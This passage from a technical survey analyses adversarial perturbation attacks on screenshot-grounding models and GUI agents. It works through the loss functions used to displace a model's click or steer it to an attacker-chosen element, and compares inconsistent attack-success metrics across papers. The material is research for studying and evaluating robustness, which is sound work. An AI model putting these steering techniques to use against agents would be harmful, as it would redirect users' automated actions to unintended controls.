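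### Building a soft click

Ran and Zhao replace the selected digit with an average, an idea that comes from training rather than attacks. *Integral Human Pose Regression* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) deals with networks that locate a person's joints by giving each position in the image a probability. The usual method takes the most probable position, which has no useful gradient, so the paper uses the probability-weighted average of all positions.

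To apply this to coordinates written as text, the attacker runs the model with teacher forcing on the correct answer and reads off the logits at each digit position. Let z(v) be the logit of digit v at one such position. A softmax over the ten digits, leaving out the rest of the vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_{w=0}^{9} e^{z(w)}}$$

Suppose that at the hundreds position the logit of 5 is about 0.4 higher than the logit of 9, and that all the other digits have very low logits. Then p(5) is about 0.6 and p(9) about 0.4. The expected digit is the average of the ten digits, weighted by these probabilities:

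$$\tilde d = \sum_{v=0}^{9} v\,p(v) = 5 \times 0.6 + 9 \times 0.4 = 6.6$$

No such digit exists, but 6.6 varies smoothly with the logits, and the logits vary smoothly with the pixels. If the tens digit is certainly 1 and the ones digit certainly 2, multiplying by the place values gives the soft coordinate:

$$\tilde c = 100 \times 6.6 + 10 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 672$$

The same calculation gives a soft vertical coordinate. For a point model such as UGround, the two together are the soft click. For OS-Atlas, the attacker computes four soft coordinates, one for each edge of the box, and takes the centre. If r̃ is the soft click and u is the centre of the ground-truth region, the objective is

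$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \|\tilde r - u\|_2^2$$

This loss depends on place value and digit size. The expected digit d̃ changes with the logit of digit v at the rate p(v)(v − d̃), so changing a logit has the most effect when its digit is far from the current average and already has some probability. In the example, raising the logit of 9 moves the soft coordinate at a rate of 96 units per unit of logit. The same probabilities at the ones position would give a rate of 0.96.

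The attacker needs everything the likelihood objective requires, and must also know how the model splits numbers into tokens. Ran and Zhao tested two models that use one token per digit. Some other language models have single tokens for longer numbers, and for those the average would have to include all the number tokens, as Zausinger and colleagues' training loss allows.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) had already used a similar average to attack models that control a robot arm. These models output each movement as seven numbers, most of which are limited to 256 bins. Shifting a number to the neighbouring bin changes the movement too little to matter, so a loss that only made the correct bin improbable could achieve very little. The attack instead computes the average, called a "soft" action, from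 the bin probabilities and pushes it towards whichever end of the range is further from the correct value.

Ran and Zhao's objective pushes the soft click away from the button's centre towards whichever side it already lies on, because the gradient of a squared distance points that way. If a button touches the right edge of the screen and the soft click starts slightly right of its centre, the first steps push the click towards that edge, where it cannot leave the button. The attack may still succeed by moving the click up or down, but choosing the further side in advance, as Wang and colleagues do, would avoid the problem.

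### Where the soft click and the real click differ

In the worked example, the soft coordinate has moved 160 units, from 512 to 672, which is well outside the button. The real click is still at 512 because greedy decoding selects the most probable hundreds digit, which is still 5.

The table compares the likelihood and soft-click objectives on this case and three others. It assumes that the digits not mentioned are certain and don't change when an earlier digit does.

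| Digit probabilities | Cross-entropy of "512" | Soft coordinate | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds: 5 at 0.6, 9 at 0.4 | 0.51 | 672 | 512 |
| Hundreds: 5 at 0.4, 9 at 0.6 | 0.92 | 752 | 912 |
| Ones: 2 at 0.4, 9 at 0.6 | 0.92 | 516.2 | 519 |
| Hundreds: 1 at 0.46, 5 at 0.10, 9 at 0.44 | 2.30 | 504 | 112 |

Cross-entropy is the same in the second and third rows, although the click misses the button by hundreds of units in one and stays on it in the other. The soft coordinate separates them clearly, but it fails in the last row. The model's answer has moved 400 units to the left there, but the soft coordinate has moved only 8 because the high probability of 9 cancels out the high probability of 1.

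Zausinger and colleagues found the same flaw in one version of their training loss, which treats a model that gives 0 and 8 equal probability as if it had predicted 4. Their other version averages the distances instead of the digits, so errors in opposite directions add up. In the last row, the average distance of the hundreds digit from 5 is 3.6, or 360 units. An attacker could maximise this distance too, but Ran and Zhao left it out of their comparison of objectives. It wouldn't help in the first row, where it gives the same 160 units as the soft coordinate.

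The gap in the first row is less serious for displacement than it looks, because it closes if the attack pushes far enough. As long as 5 is the most probable hundreds digit, the expected digit cannot exceed 7.33, which it reaches when 5, 8 and 9 each have probability one third. If the other digits are certain, this gives a soft coordinate of about 745. Above that, the most probable hundreds digit must be 6 or higher, so any three-digit answer is at least 600 and misses the button. An attacker who needs one particular digit has no such guarantee, which is why the soft click works badly for steering.

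The gap between teacher forcing and free generation also matters here. If greedy decoding produces "4" instead of the reference "5", the next digit could be a 9, and an answer of 495 would still fall inside the button despite the wrong hundreds digit.

The reference answer also fixes the number of digits. If the correct coordinate is 48, there is no hundreds position, so the soft coordinate cannot exceed 99 however strong the perturbation is. In free generation, the model could write a third digit and move the click much farther.

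Restricting the softmax to digits also hides how much probability the model gives to other tokens. If the digit 5 has a probability of 0.06 and 9 has 0.04, with the rest on words and punctuation, the restricted probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4, so the loss would not show that the model was about to stop giving coordinates. This did not matter in Ran and Zhao's experiments, because all 2,194 answers produced under this objective were readable.

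For models that output boxes, the soft click depends only on the box's centre, so changing only the box's size does not affect the objective. Such a change can still be enough to fail the IoU test used for photographs.

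## Loss functions for steering the prediction to a chosen place

A targeted attack needs digits that put the click in one chosen place, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed with any digits that move the click off the right element. A targeted loss therefore has to include the chosen location. Maximising the distance between image embeddings involves no location, and Ran and Zhao leave it out of their targeted tests. Reversing the likelihood loss gives the standard targeted objective. The soft-click loss can also be reversed, but it can then reach its minimum while the real click is far from the target.

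### Making the target's text probable

The attacker writes the target location in the model's own format and changes the image to make that text as probable as possible. If y*₁ to y*_T are the tokens of the target answer, the objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, I+\delta, q)$$

Gao and colleagues use this objective on photographs, and Zhao and colleagues use it on screenshots. The probabilities come from teacher forcing, with the target as the reference answer and the user's instruction unchanged. OS-Atlas repeats the instruction before it gives a box, so its reference answer pairs the user's instruction with the box of a different element.

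The targeted objective behaves better than the untargeted one. A log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, so the attacker cannot keep gaining from a single token. The gradient with respect to a token's logit again has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This concentrates the gradient on target tokens that are still improbable, whereas in an untargeted attack it gives the least influence to the digits the model is most sure of.

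The gap between teacher forcing and free generation also disappears once the attack raises the probability of the whole target string above one half. Every token then has a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding selects each one and reproduces the string. This condition is equivalent to a cross-entropy, summed over the target tokens, below ln 2 (about 0.69).

When the loss is above 0.69, greedy decoding is not guaranteed to produce the target. For example, if the target is 512 and the model gives "5" a probability of 0.45 and "9" a probability of 0.55 as the first digit, greedy decoding picks "9", even if "1" and "2" are certain to follow a "5".

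### Exclusive and permuted targets

Gao and colleagues use the likelihood objective for both their exclusive attack, which has one target box b_u for every phrase, and their permuted attack, which gives each phrase the next object's box. If the N objects in a photograph have boxes b₀ to b_{N−1}, the target for phrase i is

$$\text{exclusive: } b^*_i = b_u \qquad\qquad \text{permuted: } b^*_i = b_{(i+1) \bmod N}$$

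"Mod N" means the remainder after division by N, so the last object wraps around to the first. The table shows both kinds of target for a made-up photograph of three objects, with boxes in thousandths of the image. The exclusive target is the top-left corner that Gao and colleagues use.

| Phrase | Correct box | Exclusive target | Permuted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: "cup" | 120, 400, 260, 620 | 0, 0, 200, 200 | 380, 450, 640, 700 |
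| 1: "plate" | 380, 450, 640, 700 | 0, 0, 200, 200 | 720, 430, 790, 690 |
| 2: "fork" | 720, 430, 790, 690 | 0, 0, 200, 200 | 120, 400, 260, 620 |

Gao and colleagues number their phrases from 1, but their formula only works if the numbering starts from 0. With their numbering and three objects, it would assign the second phrase to box 0, which does not exist. This looks like a notation error, since their text describes moving each box to the next object.

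They found the permuted attack harder and suggest this is because the exclusive target is larger and fixed, while the permuted targets are finer and vary in position. The IoU test supports the point about size. If the other three edges are correct, the right edge of the corner box can fall up to 100 units short before the IoU drops to 0.5, but the right edge of the fork's box can fall only 35 units short. The attack on the fork's box therefore has to get the hundreds digit right and the tens digit nearly right.

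### One image for one phrase, or one for all

Gao and colleagues describe attacks on all the objects in an image, but their formulas contain only one phrase. The paper does not specify whether the experiments used a separate image for each phrase or one image for all of them. This choice affects how difficult the attacks are.

An objective for a single image would add up the log-likelihoods. With y*ᵢ for the text of phrase i's target box, it would be

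$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \log p(y^*_i \mid I+\delta, q_i)$$

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, optimised a sum of this kind, though not for grounding. They attacked three general vision-language models with a budget of 16/255, usually aiming to make the model answer "unknown" to every question about an image. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer matched the target text exactly. Images optimised on one prompt worked poorly on others. Using five prompts helped considerably, but adding more than about ten brought little further improvement. To make the images work across more prompts, the method also changes the prompts' embeddings to resist the attack while it optimises the image, much as Chen and colleagues did in their attack on masks.

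If Gao and colleagues made one image per phrase, the exclusive and permuted attacks are the same problem with different target boxes. Their explanation based on size and position could then account for the whole difference in difficulty. But the attacker would have to know the user's phrase in advance, and the results would not show that one image can redirect every phrase.

If the exclusive and permuted attacks each used one image for all phrases, they pose different problems. A perturbation that makes the model ignore the phrase and always return the corner would solve the exclusive problem. It would fail at the permuted one, because the model must still tell "cup" from "plate" to return the plate's box for "cup" and the fork's box for "plate". Luo and colleagues' experiments resemble the exclusive attack, since all the prompts share one target text, so they provide little evidence about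 whether a joint permuted attack is feasible.

The safer reading of Gao and colleagues' results is the weaker one, that an attacker who knows the phrase can often choose the box.

### Why reversing the soft click fails

The soft click, which replaces each digit with its probability-weighted average, has a smooth gradient and works well for displacement. An obvious way to steer is to minimise its distance from the centre of the target region, u*:

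$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \|\tilde r - u^*\|_2^2$$

Ran and Zhao give a counterexample. Suppose the target's hundreds digit is 5, and the model gives 1 a probability of 0.48, 8 a probability of 0.16 and 9 a probability of 0.36. The expected digit is

$$1 \times 0.48 + 8 \times 0.16 + 9 \times 0.36 = 5$$

Suppose the target coordinate is 512 and the last two digits are certain. The expected value of the first digit is 5, so the soft coordinate is 512, but greedy decoding returns 1 for that digit and the decoded coordinate is 112. If the soft vertical coordinate also matches its target, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so PGD makes no further progress even though the digit 5 has zero probability.

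An attack that follows the gradient of a digit's average value can make the wrong digit more probable. Suppose the hundreds digit starts as 1 with probability 0.90, 5 with probability 0.02 and 9 with probability 0.08, so the average is 1.72. Raising the logit of 5 increases the average at a rate of 0.02 × (5 − 1.72), or about 0.07, while raising the logit of 9 increases it at a rate of 0.08 × (9 − 1.72), or about 0.58. A gradient step toward an average of 5 therefore raises the logit of 9 more than the logit of 5, even though the attacker needs a 5. The likelihood objective instead raises the logit of 5 and lowers the logit of 9, because the log-probability of 5 rises at a rate of 0.98 with the logit of 5 and falls at a rate of 0.08 with the logit of 9.

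Errors can also cancel between digits. If the hundreds digit is 5 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4, its average is 4.6. With a tens digit of 5 and a ones digit of 2, the soft coordinate is 460 + 50 + 2 = 512, but greedy decoding returns 552 if the later digits stay the same.

Zausinger and colleagues use a training loss with the same flaw, but they argue that false minima are rare because the softmax exaggerates differences between logits. They also always add a cross-entropy loss, which penalises a distribution that has the right average but little probability on the right digit. The reversed soft click has no such term. False minima may also matter more in an attack than in training, because PGD searches for a low loss on one particular image.

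Ran and Zhao's measurements suggest that the soft click can land near the target while the click the model generates lands far from it. They compared the soft click at the end of each attack with the click the model then generated. When the reversed soft-click attack failed on OS-Atlas, the median distance from the centre of the target was 0.028 for the soft click and 0.396 for the generated click, with screen width and height each scaled to 1. On UGround, the distances were 0.071 and 0.358. In the median failure on either model, only a third of the target digits were the most probable digit at their position, even under teacher forcing.

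### Weighting the digits by place value

Since greedy decoding selects the most probable token, Ran and Zhao return to the probability of the target digits. The simplest version adds up the cross-entropy of the digits alone, leaving out brackets, commas and any other text, and gives every digit equal weight. Their main targeted loss instead multiplies each digit's cross-entropy by its place value. Let d*_{k,j} be digit j of the target's k-th coordinate, p_{k,j} the probabilities of the ten digits at that position, and a_{k,j} the place value, which is 100, 10 or 1 in a three-digit number. The loss is

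$$L = -\,\frac{\sum_{k,j} a_{k,j} \log p_{k,j}(d^*_{k,j})}{\sum_{k,j} a_{k,j}}$$

For a single coordinate of 512, this becomes

$$L = -\,\frac{100 \log p(5) + 10 \log p(1) + \log p(2)}{111}$$

The hundreds digit has a weight of 100/111 (90.1%), the tens digit 10/111 (9.0%), and the ones digit 1/111 (0.9%). Dividing by 111 makes losses comparable between targets but does not affect the attack, because the divisor is the same at every step and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

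Two possible model states show the effect of the weights. In state A, the target digits 5, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. In state B, they have probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, and the digit 9 has the remaining 0.6 at the hundreds position. State A gives an answer between 510 and 519, while state B gives one in the 900s. With equal weights, the loss is 0.61 for A and 0.38 for B, so the state that misses the target by about 400 units has the lower loss. With the place weights, the loss is 0.12 for A and 0.84 for B.

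The weights also change which digits influence the attack most. The influence of a target digit's logit is its weight multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the digit's predicted probability. If the hundreds digit has a probability of 0.95 and the ones digit 0.2, equal weights of 1 give them influences of 0.05 and 0.8, so the attack mostly works on the ones digit. Place weights of 100 and 1 change these influences to 5 and 0.8, and the hundreds digit keeps the greater influence until its probability exceeds 0.992.

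The price is less certainty about the last digit. Ran and Zhao measured the mean probability of the target digits under teacher forcing, after attacks with each loss:

| Model | Weights | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | Equal | 0.818 | 0.671 | 0.364 |
| OS-Atlas | By place value | 0.922 | 0.730 | 0.184 |
| UGround | Equal | 0.691 | 0.612 | 0.528 |
| UGround | By place value | 0.851 | 0.710 | 0.302 |

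This trade-off is worthwhile for most targets, because a wrong ones digit moves a coordinate by at most 9 units. The median target covers 0.8% of the screen. If it were a square on the 0-to-1000 scale, its sides would be about 89 units long, and a click at the centre would have about 45 units to spare in each direction. The smallest target in the experiments covered only 0.018% of the screen. A square of that size has less than 7 units to spare, so a wrong ones digit can make the click miss. This can also happen with a wide but very short target, such as a line of text.

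*IoU-PD* (2026), a method for training language models to draw boxes, also gives larger weights to more significant digits. It keeps a neutral weight for brackets and commas, whereas Ran and Zhao's loss omits them. With a two-digit target such as 48, their loss covers the "4" and the "8" but not the comma that should follow, so it doesn't directly prevent the model from adding a digit and writing 480.

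Two-digit coordinates also receive less total weight than three-digit ones because they have no hundreds digit. For the point (48, 512), the place values add up to 11 for the horizontal coordinate and 111 for the vertical one, so the horizontal coordinate receives only 9% of the total weight. The tens digits have equal weights, and an error of 10 units moves the click equally far horizontally or vertically.

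### One string for a whole region

A targeted click attack succeeds if the click lands anywhere inside the target region, but all of these likelihood losses use a single string as the target. Suppose the target region is a button with the box (480, 300, 544, 340). The reference answer for a point model is again the centre, (512, 320), but a click on any of the button's 65 × 41 = 2,665 points with whole-number coordinates, borders included, would count.

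An objective that matched the success condition would add up the probabilities of all the answers that lead to a click in the target region. With r(y) for the click that results from answer y, it would be

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \log \sum_{y:\, r(y) \in B_{\mathrm{tgt}}} p(y \mid I+\delta, q)$$

The single-string objective is a lower bound on this one, because the reference answer is one of the terms in the sum. The bound can be loose. For example, a model might assign a probability of 1 to the vertical coordinate and to "51" as the first two digits of the horizontal one, and 0.1 to each possible last digit. All ten answers hit the button, but the string "512" has a probability of only 0.1 and a cross-entropy of 2.3.

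Place weights reduce that penalty to 0.02, but they still do not measure how far the answer is from the target. The answer 498 is 14 units from 512 and lands on the button, while 598 is 86 units away and misses. Suppose that in each case the model gives the first wrong digit a high probability and the target digit a probability of 0.01. The wrong hundreds digit of 498 then adds about 4.1 to the loss, and the wrong tens digit of 598 adds about 0.4. The loss is therefore lower for the miss than for the hit. This happens whenever a region spans a multiple of 100, as this button does.

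Like the untargeted likelihood loss, this loss treats all wrong values of a digit alike, which Ran and Zhao list as a limitation. For example, the answers 522 and 592 can have the same loss even though only 522 hits the button.

*Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025), on grounding in screenshots, describes a training technique that suggests a compromise. When the correct digit is 5, label smoothing assigns some of the target probability to 4 and 6, so a near miss is penalized less than a distant one. The paper derives smoothed labels that approximate a loss based on numerical distance, but reports that the benefit scaled poorly. In an attack, smoothing within a digit would help with 522 but not with 498, where the hundreds digit has to change along with the others.

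Summing over the whole region has two drawbacks. It takes more computation, because the probability of a digit depends on the digits before it and the attacker would have to evaluate many different beginnings of the answer instead of one. Greedy decoding can also miss a region that is probable as a whole. Suppose the hundreds digit is 4 with probability 0.3, 5 with probability 0.3 and 9 with probability 0.4, and that every continuation after a 4 or a 5 lands on the button. The region has a probability of 0.6, but greedy decoding writes "9". It would not miss a single string with a probability of 0.6. None of the three grounding papers optimises the sum, and aiming at one string is easier to defend as a shortcut when the model decodes greedily.

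### Four numbers or two

The length of the target string depends on the model's output format. A point such as (512, 320) has six digits, while a box such as 480, 300, 544, 340 has twelve. If every target digit has a probability of 0.9 given the digits before it, the point has a probability of 0.53 and the box 0.28, so the box is harder to produce exactly.

A click attack, though, only needs a box whose centre is on the button, so errors in opposite edges can cancel. The box 380, 300, 644, 340 is 100 units too wide on each side and still gives a click at (512, 320), although it would fail the IoU test for photographs. An error in only one edge doesn't cancel. If the left edge is at 380 and the right edge is correct, the click moves by 50 units and misses the button, which extends only 32 units from its centre.

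Zhao and colleagues suggest that box targets are "more challenging", because their targeted attack worked less well on OS-Atlas, which outputs boxes, than on the models that output points. Their corner target is also tiny. If it has the screen's proportions, the box's centre can miss the middle of the target by only about 10 units in each direction.

Ran and Zhao's measurements suggest that free generation is part of the difficulty. After attacks with the place-weighted loss on OS-Atlas, 96.1% of the target's hundreds digits were the most probable digit under teacher forcing, but only 58.0% appeared in the generated answers. On UGround, the share fell from 90.0% to 76.6%. Wrong hundreds digits alone cannot explain the drop on OS-Atlas, because even if each of the 3.9% that failed under teacher forcing had made all four hundreds digits of its box wrong, about 84% would still have been correct.

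The sacrificed ones digits may explain some of the rest. If the model writes 487 instead of 480 for the left edge of a box, the edge is only 7 units out, but the model then generates the other three numbers from a prefix that the attacker never used in the optimisation. In a point, only one number follows the first, so an early error can affect less of the output. The failed attacks fit this account. Among them, the median place-weighted probability of the target digits was 0.856 on OS-Atlas and 0.634 on UGround, so failures on OS-Atlas more often followed an optimisation that had nearly succeeded. But the two models also differ in their training and in the text that surrounds the coordinates. Separating these causes would require attacking a single model that can answer in both formats, with the same targets for each.

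## How attack success is measured

Researchers test an attack by running the model on the perturbed images and counting the successes. Papers on grounding use at least five different measures of success, and most papers call theirs the attack success rate (ASR). The same model outputs can therefore give an untargeted attack a score of 50% in one paper and 62.5% in another.

### Five measures

Take a test with n queries, each made up of an image and a phrase. Let cᵢ be 1 if the model answers query i correctly on the original image and 0 if it doesn't, and let aᵢ be the same for the perturbed image. The accuracy before and after the attack is

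$$A_{\mathrm{clean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \qquad\qquad A_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

For untargeted attacks, Gao and colleagues simply report the accuracy that is left, A_adv, so a low number means a strong attack. Zhao and colleagues report the relative drop, which is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes:

$$D = \frac{A_{\mathrm{clean}} - A_{\mathrm{adv}}}{A_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

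Ran and Zhao consider only the queries that the model answers correctly before the attack (the clean-correct set) and report the share it gets wrong afterward. Yang and colleagues measure their pasted-icon attacks the same way.

$$F = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,(1 - a_i)}{\sum_i c_i}$$

For targeted attacks, researchers count the predictions that reach the target. If S is the set of queries that count, and Pᵢ and rᵢ are the box and the click that the model returns on the perturbed image, the two usual measures are

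$$T_{\mathrm{box}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}(P_i, B_{\mathrm{tgt},i}) > 0.5\big] \qquad\qquad T_{\mathrm{click}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[r_i \in B_{\mathrm{tgt},i}\big]$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues use the box measure, and Ran and Zhao use the click measure.

Gao and colleagues label both their untargeted and their targeted results "IoU@0.5". They compare predictions with the ground-truth box in the untargeted test, where a successful attack lowers the score, and with the target box in the targeted test, where a successful attack raises it. A score of 30% therefore means that 70% of the predicted boxes were wrong if the attack was untargeted, and that 30% reached the target if it was targeted.

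### Ten queries, eight answers

Suppose a model answers eight of ten queries correctly before an attack. After the attack, it answers five of those eight incorrectly and one of the other two correctly. Two of the five new errors match the attacker's target. The table groups the queries by outcome.

| Before the attack | Queries | Right afterwards | On target afterwards | Wrong elsewhere afterwards |
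|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These ten outcomes produce eight different numbers:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| Accuracy left | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Absolute drop | 80 − 40 | 40 points |
| Relative drop | (80 − 40) / 80 | 50% |
| Clean-correct queries that became wrong | 5 / 8 | 62.5% |
| Targeted success, all queries | 2 / 10 | 20% |
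| Targeted success, clean-correct queries | 2 / 8 | 25% |
| Targeted success, newly wrong answers | 2 / 5 | 40% |

The relative drop is smaller than the clean-correct rate because it gives the model credit for the answer that the attack accidentally repaired. The exact relation is

$$D = F - \frac{\sum_i (1 - c_i)\,a_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

In the example this is 5/8 − 1/8 = 4/8. The two measures can differ by at most (1 − A_clean) / A_clean, so the choice between them matters more for less accurate models. UGround answers 96.21% of Zhao and colleagues' queries about text on phone screens correctly, which limits the difference to about 4 percentage points. SeeClick's model answers only 22.66% of the queries about web icons correctly. It gets more than three times as many of these wrong as right, so the wrong answers an attack corrects could in principle offset all the right answers it changes to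 wrong ones.

The clean-correct rate has its own bias because it counts correct answers that become wrong but not wrong answers that become correct. If slight changes to images flip equal numbers of borderline answers in each direction, accuracy stays the same but the clean-correct rate is above zero. Adding random noise within the same budget, as Ran and Zhao do for one of their baselines, gives an idea of how much of a score comes from this effect.

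Some definitions of attack success rate (ASR) don't fully specify how to calculate it. In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) lower the accuracy of a grounding model and "calculate the drops as ASR". If accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, the ASR could be 40%, counting the drop in percentage points, or 50%, counting it as a share of the original accuracy.

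For a targeted attack, each denominator gives a rate with a different meaning. The 20% is the chance that any given request ends up where the attacker wants. The 25% is the chance that the attack redirects a request to the target when the model would otherwise have handled it correctly, which is probably closest to what people mean by a successful attack. The 40% is the chance that a displaced prediction lands on the target, and it doesn't measure how often the attack displaces predictions. An attack that displaced just one of the eight correct answers and put it on target would score 100% on this measure, but only 12.5% of the clean-correct set.

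Zhao and colleagues measure the relative drop as a fraction of the model's original accuracy, but the targeted rate as a fraction of all queries, including those the model gets wrong without any attack. In the example, an attack that changed the prediction to the target on every query the model originally got right, and left the other two predictions unchanged, would have a relative drop of 100% but a targeted rate of 80%.

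Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare success rates that are not comparable. Their subject is jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests, but the argument also applies to grounding. A fair comparison requires that the quantities the rates estimate be worth comparing and that each rate be a valid measurement of its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Adding more patients would not make that comparison fair. Likewise, testing ten thousand queries instead of ten would make the relative drop and the clean-correct rate more precise, but they would still measure different things.

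### A different exam for every model

Because each model has its own clean-correct set, two models with the same success rate may have been tested on different queries. Yang and colleagues started with 885 tasks that both UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B answer correctly, then scored each further model on the tasks in this pool that it also answers correctly. That was about 98% of the pool for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 11%, or roughly 100 tasks, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

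Qwen2.5-VL-7B also has the highest success rate in Yang and colleagues' main results, above 86%, but even randomly chosen icons at random places reach 82% on it. The model fails nine in ten tasks that are easy for two other models, so it may solve the remaining tenth only unreliably. The failures could also come from a prompt or a coordinate scale that doesn't suit the model. Either way, its score is a poor basis for ranking it against models that answered nearly all of the 885 tasks, and Yang and colleagues caution that the small pool of tasks limits direct comparison.

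One remedy is to score all models on the queries they all answer correctly without an attack. Of the same 1,272 tasks in Ran and Zhao's evaluation, the correctly answered set contains 1,071 for OS-Atlas and 1,123 for UGround, so at least 922 tasks must be in both sets. However, a common set excludes the harder queries, and adding one weak model can leave almost no queries in it.

Targeted and untargeted success rates can also be measured on different sets of tasks. Ran and Zhao's targeted tests require a second annotated element on the screen, which leaves 769 tasks that OS-Atlas gets right without an attack and 801 that UGround gets right. Their untargeted rate for OS-Atlas therefore includes 302 tasks that the targeted rate excludes.

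### A shifted box

Whether an attack counts as successful depends partly on how the prediction is tested. Suppose the ground-truth box for a button runs from 480 to 544 horizontally, and an attack shifts the model's box 26 units to the right without changing its size, so that it runs from 506 to 570. The overlap is 38 units wide and the two boxes together span 90, so the IoU is 38/90, or about 0.42. This is below the 0.5 threshold, so the attack counts as a success. But the centre of the predicted box is at (506 + 570) / 2 = 538, which is still on the button, so an agent that clicks the centre will click the right element.

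If the predicted box is the same size as the true box but shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, the IoU is (1 − s) / (1 + s). The IoU falls to 0.5 when s reaches 1/3, but the predicted box's centre stays inside the true box until s exceeds 1/2. For shifts between 1/3 and 1/2, an untargeted attack succeeds by the IoU test but fails by the click test. A targeted attack that leaves the predicted box this far from the target box succeeds by the click test but fails by the IoU test.

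Other benchmarks use different criteria. *MP-GUI* (2025) scores boxes on screenshots at IoU thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and also by whether the centre is inside the ground truth. For tasks that call for a box, *PointerBench* (2026) requires the prediction to cover at least 90% of the annotated box and at least 70% of the prediction to lie inside it. This test is more lenient about extra margin around the target than about cutting part of it off. Any box that meets both conditions has an IoU of at least 0.65. The table gives the largest sideways shift that each test accepts.

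| Test | Largest accepted shift, as a share of the box's width |
|---|---|
| *PointerBench* | 10% |
| IoU of 0.7 | 17.6% |
| IoU of 0.5 | 33.3% |
| Centre inside the box | 50% |
| IoU of 0.3 | 53.8% |
| IoU of 0.1 | 81.8% |

A predicted box whose IoU with another box is above 0.5 always has its centre inside that box. For a fixed set of predicted boxes, replacing the 0.5 IoU test with the click test can therefore only lower the untargeted success rate and raise the targeted one. *IAG*, the backdoor attack that names its target in words, requires an IoU above 0.5 with the attacker's box on photographs but only a centre inside that box on screenshots. Because the photograph test is stricter, the gap between the two sets of scores isn't a reliable measure of which kind of image is easier to attack.

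The annotated box only approximates where a click has the intended effect. Yuan and colleagues found that 17.7% of working targets on a code-hosting site and 31.2% on an online shop either had pixels outside the box that led to the same outcome or had pixels inside it that did nothing. Counting clicks on those outside pixels as misses inflates untargeted success, since the clicks still work. Targeted success is also inflated when a click lands on an inert pixel in the attacker's region, because it counts as a hit even though nothing happens.

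The model in *Seg2Click* (2026) marks a region of the screen and clicks the region's centroid. For one radio button, the region also covered the text label beside it, so the click landed on the label, outside the annotated box. Many interfaces accept a click on the label, but a screenshot can't show whether this one does, and finding out would require running the program.

### Hits that need no attack

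A model sometimes returns the attacker's target on the original image by mistake. The attack's own contribution is therefore T₁ − T₀, where T₀ is the targeted success rate on unperturbed images and T₁ is the rate on perturbed ones. Gao and colleagues report T₀ in rows marked "no attack", where they keep the original images and swap only the labels.

Tian and colleagues' experiments on RefCOCO+ show how much the baseline can matter. They attacked ALBEF, a vision-language model from 2021, with the box of another object as the target, or the top left corner when the photograph had only one object. With PGD and a budget of 2/255, the results were:

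| Test pictures | Targeted success, T₁ | Gain, T₁ − T₀ | Baseline, T₀ | Rate in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several people (test A) | 16.40% | 6.00 points | 10.40% | 6.70% |
| Several other objects (test B) | 25.73% | 4.80 points | 20.93% | 6.07% |

The pictures in test B are much easier to attack when measured by the raw rate, but those in test A are slightly easier when measured by the gain. The high baseline on test B is expected because ALBEF answers only 46.30% of those queries correctly, and many of its errors presumably select another object.

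The rates in their main results match a third calculation, the gain divided by the share of queries that were not already on target:

$$\frac{T_1 - T_0}{1 - T_0} = \frac{0.2573 - 0.2093}{1 - 0.2093} \approx 0.061$$

The choice between raw and adjusted rates also affects how effective a defence looks. Tian and colleagues retrained ALBEF to pay less attention to function words such as "the" and "of". On test B, the raw targeted rate fell from 25.73% to 20.26%, a reduction of about a fifth. But 20.26% is 0.14 points below the retrained model's own baseline, so the main results list the adjusted rate as zero, a complete reduction. The adjusted figure describes the attack better, because a defence can't be expected to remove hits that the attack didn't cause, but it doesn't show that the model still returns the target about one time in five.

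Another solution is to test only clean-correct queries, where the model's click lands in the ground-truth region before the attack. If the target region doesn't overlap the ground truth, none of these clicks start in the target, so T₀, the rate of target hits before the attack, is zero. This is the case for Ran and Zhao's targeted rates.

Even with a zero baseline, some hits may be luck, because an attack that merely scatters clicks will land some of them on the target. If the clicks were spread evenly, the expected share of hits would equal the target's share of the screen, which is 0.8% for Ran and Zhao's median target and 52.4% for their largest. This is only a rough guide, because models tend to click on elements rather than empty background. A better control would be to run an untargeted attack and count how many of its clicks land in the same target regions.

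### Where the target is and how big

Published success rates for targeted attacks are based on targets of very different sizes. Gao and colleagues' corner box covers 4% of the photograph, while Zhao and colleagues' corner region covers 0.04% of the screen. The attack on the larger target succeeds only if the model outputs a matching box, whereas the attack on the smaller one needs only a click inside the region. A lower success rate on the smaller target may therefore reflect differences between the targets more than differences between the models.

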